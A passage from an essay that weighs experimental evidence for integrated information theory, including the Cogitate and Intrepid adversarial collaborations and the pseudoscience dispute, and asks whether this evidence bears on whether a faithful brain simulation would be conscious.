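Some researchers are content with this because they don't accept IIT's identity claim. Albantakis distinguishes "strong" IIT, which identifies an experience with a cause-effect structure, from "weak" IIT, which looks only for correlations between consciousness and measures of integrated information. Pedro Mediano and colleagues argued for the weak version in 2022. It is much easier to test, because researchers can check whether a measure tracks consciousness in people without searching through every partition of a brain.

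Weak IIT doesn't settle whether the simulated brain would be conscious. It doesn't specify whether to measure the simulated neurons or the transistors, and a correlation found in living people doesn't establish a sufficient condition for consciousness in a computer. Someone who accepts weak IIT can be a functionalist or can agree with Seth that only living things have experiences. Much of the evidence that people cite for IIT supports the weak version, so the strong version needs separate support.

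### What IIT has explained and predicted in people

IIT requires a conscious system to balance having many possible states with acting as one system. The best evidence for IIT is that several very different ways of losing consciousness all disturb this balance. Besides the modular cerebellum, Marshall and colleagues discuss seizures and sleep. In some epileptic seizures, neurons across much of the brain fire together, so they interact a lot but have few different states, and the patient may lose consciousness. In dreamless sleep, cortical neurons repeatedly fall silent together for a moment, which interrupts the chain of effects that one group of neurons would otherwise have on the rest.

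Seizures are especially useful evidence against the simple idea that more activity or more connection means more consciousness. Marshall and colleagues note that IIT predicted the need for this balance before anyone had developed the PCI to measure it, and they claim that no other theory did. This counts in IIT's favor, because a theory deserves more credit for predicting a result than for explaining it afterwards. But the balance is a property of how the brain's activity unfolds, and Bensaid's model reproduces it on a desktop computer. The successful prediction therefore supports the claim that integration matters, but it doesn't show whether the hardware itself has to be integrated.

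More recent experiments compare rival theories directly. In an *adversarial collaboration*, supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on the results that would count against each theory. The best known is Cogitate, which tested IIT against the global neuronal workspace. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, and Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*).

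In the experiment, 256 people looked at clearly visible pictures, such as faces and objects, for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded blood flow in some participants' brains, magnetic fields in others, and electrical activity in people with epilepsy, using electrodes that surgeons had already implanted.

Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture disappeared, because the contents of consciousness change then too, but the researchers generally didn't find one. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that poor equipment can't explain this, since other areas responded clearly to the disappearance and the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the picture appeared. IIT predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronized with one another for as long as the picture was visible, and they didn't. IIT's defenders answer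 that the back of the cortex carried the most information about what people saw and stayed active for as long as they saw it, as IIT had also predicted.

Neither failure much changes the odds that a simulated brain would be conscious. The simulation includes both the front and the back of the cortex, so it doesn't matter which of them supports experience. If workspace theory is wrong about the prefrontal cortex, a functionalist can look for another computation that underlies consciousness. The missing synchrony is a problem for IIT, but the prediction relied on extra assumptions about where the brain's main complex is and how its integration would appear in recordings. A defender can give up one of these assumptions and keep the theory's conclusion about computers.

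### Switching off neurons that are already silent

A second adversarial collaboration, Intrepid, is testing IIT's claim that silent but working neurons contribute to experience. According to the University of Amsterdam's *INTREPID* page, it compares IIT with neurorepresentationalism, led by Cyriel Pennartz, and active inference, led by Karl Friston. Both of these theories hold that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. In September 2025, a review by members of the collaboration, Corcoran, Haun and colleagues' *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness*, still described the three theories as under investigation.

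In one of the experiments, mice judge where stimuli are on a screen. The researchers use light to disable a patch of visual cortex that isn't responding to the stimuli and whose neurons are nearly silent. IIT implies that silent neurons contribute to the experience of space, so disabling them should distort the space the mouse sees, even though this removes hardly any spikes. The predictive theories imply that little should change.

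The result would be hard to interpret because a mouse reports what it sees by moving, and its movements depend on neurons firing. If the mouse answers differently, some neurons that control its answer must have fired differently, and supporters of a rival theory can attribute the change to them. If it answers as before, a defender of IIT might say that its experience changed without affecting its behaviour. A clear effect would still count against the view that only active neurons matter, because it would be odd for the loss of a few stray spikes to change a stimulus's apparent position on the screen.

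If disabling silent neurons changed the mouse's answers, as IIT predicts, the result would still be compatible with a functionalism that considers what each part would do in other circumstances. On Chalmers's account, disabling a neuron changes the brain's organization even if the neuron was silent. In an accurate simulation of the mouse's brain, disabling the same neurons would change the simulated mouse's answers in the same way. Even a clear result in IIT's favor would therefore not settle the disagreement over whether the simulation is conscious.

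Tests of both kinds continue. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further comparison of the two theories in monkeys and mice. In Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness*, a researcher with a small part in Intrepid thinks a theory's main proponents are unlikely to change their minds whatever happens, but that others might.

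### Is the theory scientific?

In 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. Many of them wrote about the theory again in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, where Michał Klincewicz and others argued that it is unscientific because its core claims are untestable even in principle. On this view, experiments like Cogitate test secondary predictions about the brain, which could succeed or fail without showing whether an experience is identical to a cause-effect structure.

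Tononi and his colleagues replied in the same journal that the dispute is a clash between two paradigms. They think most of their critics start from what the brain does and assume that the right functions are enough for consciousness, whereas IIT starts from experience. Albantakis writes that experiments can validate theories of consciousness only in healthy adults who can report what they experience. IIT makes specific predictions about such people, including what should happen to their experience if the connections in their cortex change while the activity stays the same.

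The critics are right that no experiment so far has directly tested the identity claim. But "pseudoscience" is the wrong word for a theory whose supporters publish its mathematics, agree in advance on what would count against it and then report a failed prediction in *Nature*. If the lack of a direct test makes it unscientific to claim that a simulated brain feels nothing, the functionalist claim that it feels what we feel is unscientific too. Marshall and colleagues call computational functionalism a "largely unexamined assumption", and nobody has proposed an experiment that would show a running program to be conscious *because* it performs the right computation.

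### From brains to computers

Marshall and colleagues accept that nobody can test IIT directly on a computer. They propose deriving the theory from experience, testing it in healthy adults, and then extrapolating to infants, animals and machines, with confidence that depends on how well the theory has done in people. Scientists often reason this way. For example, physicists haven't directly measured the temperature at the centre of the Sun, but they are confident about it because their theories work wherever they can check them.

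Physicists, however, have varied temperature, pressure and composition separately in laboratories, so they know what effect each one has. Researchers don't have the same opportunity with human brains, because sleep and anaesthetics change the cortex's computations and its causal structure together. Marshall and colleagues say in a caption that there are reasons to think function and experience go together in humans because of evolutionary pressure. They cite earlier work in which small simulated creatures evolved more integrated circuits when their environment became more demanding. If human brains evolved in the same way, the computations and causal structure that the simulation separates have always occurred together in the only subjects we can ask about their experience.

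We can make the problem precise by inventing a rival theory, which we may call *model-level IIT*. It keeps IIT's formulas, but when a machine runs a simulation, it applies them to the simulated neurons and ignores the rule that each unit must be irreducible within. In a living brain, it applies them to real neurons, as a defender of IIT might. The probability rule for weighing two theories against some evidence *E* is

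$$\frac{P(\mathrm{IIT}\mid E)}{P(\mathrm{rival}\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid \mathrm{IIT})}{P(E\mid \mathrm{rival})}\times\frac{P(\mathrm{IIT})}{P(\mathrm{rival})}$$

If both theories predict the same result from an experiment on a brain, the middle fraction is 1 and their relative odds don't change. Someone who initially thought IIT three times as likely as its rival should still think so after a hundred successful experiments of this kind. Both theories would have become more likely relative to workspace theory, but they would still imply opposite answers about whether a faithful simulation would be conscious.

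Defenders of IIT can say that someone could invent a rival like this to any theory. We would rightly ignore a version of physics that fails inside the Sun, for example. They can also argue that a single rule for brains and machines is simpler. This is a good reply to a rival invented purely to escape the evidence.

The idea behind model-level IIT has independent support, so it isn't quite an ad hoc defence. Kanai and Ma's account explains why the stored states of a simulated neuron might belong to the machine itself, and it wasn't designed to explain away the results of a sleep experiment. A functionalist can also claim to have a single rule for brains and machines, which is to look for the organization that responds correctly to interventions. Appeals to simplicity then depend on whose rule seems more natural, and the two sides already disagree about that.

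The most useful human evidence would therefore concern the rules that IIT uses to exclude computers. Marshall and colleagues predict that the units of the brain's main complex should match the finest detail people can perceive, in both space and time. If physiologists could measure which groups of neurons are irreducible in IIT's sense, and found that their size and speed matched this detail, the middle fraction would rise above 1, because model-level IIT gives no reason to expect the match. IIT's case against the shared adder and multiplexer would then be stronger. If no group of neurons in an awake person's cortex turned out to be irreducible, the rule would be wrong about the one system we know is conscious, and its defenders could no longer use it to exclude computers.
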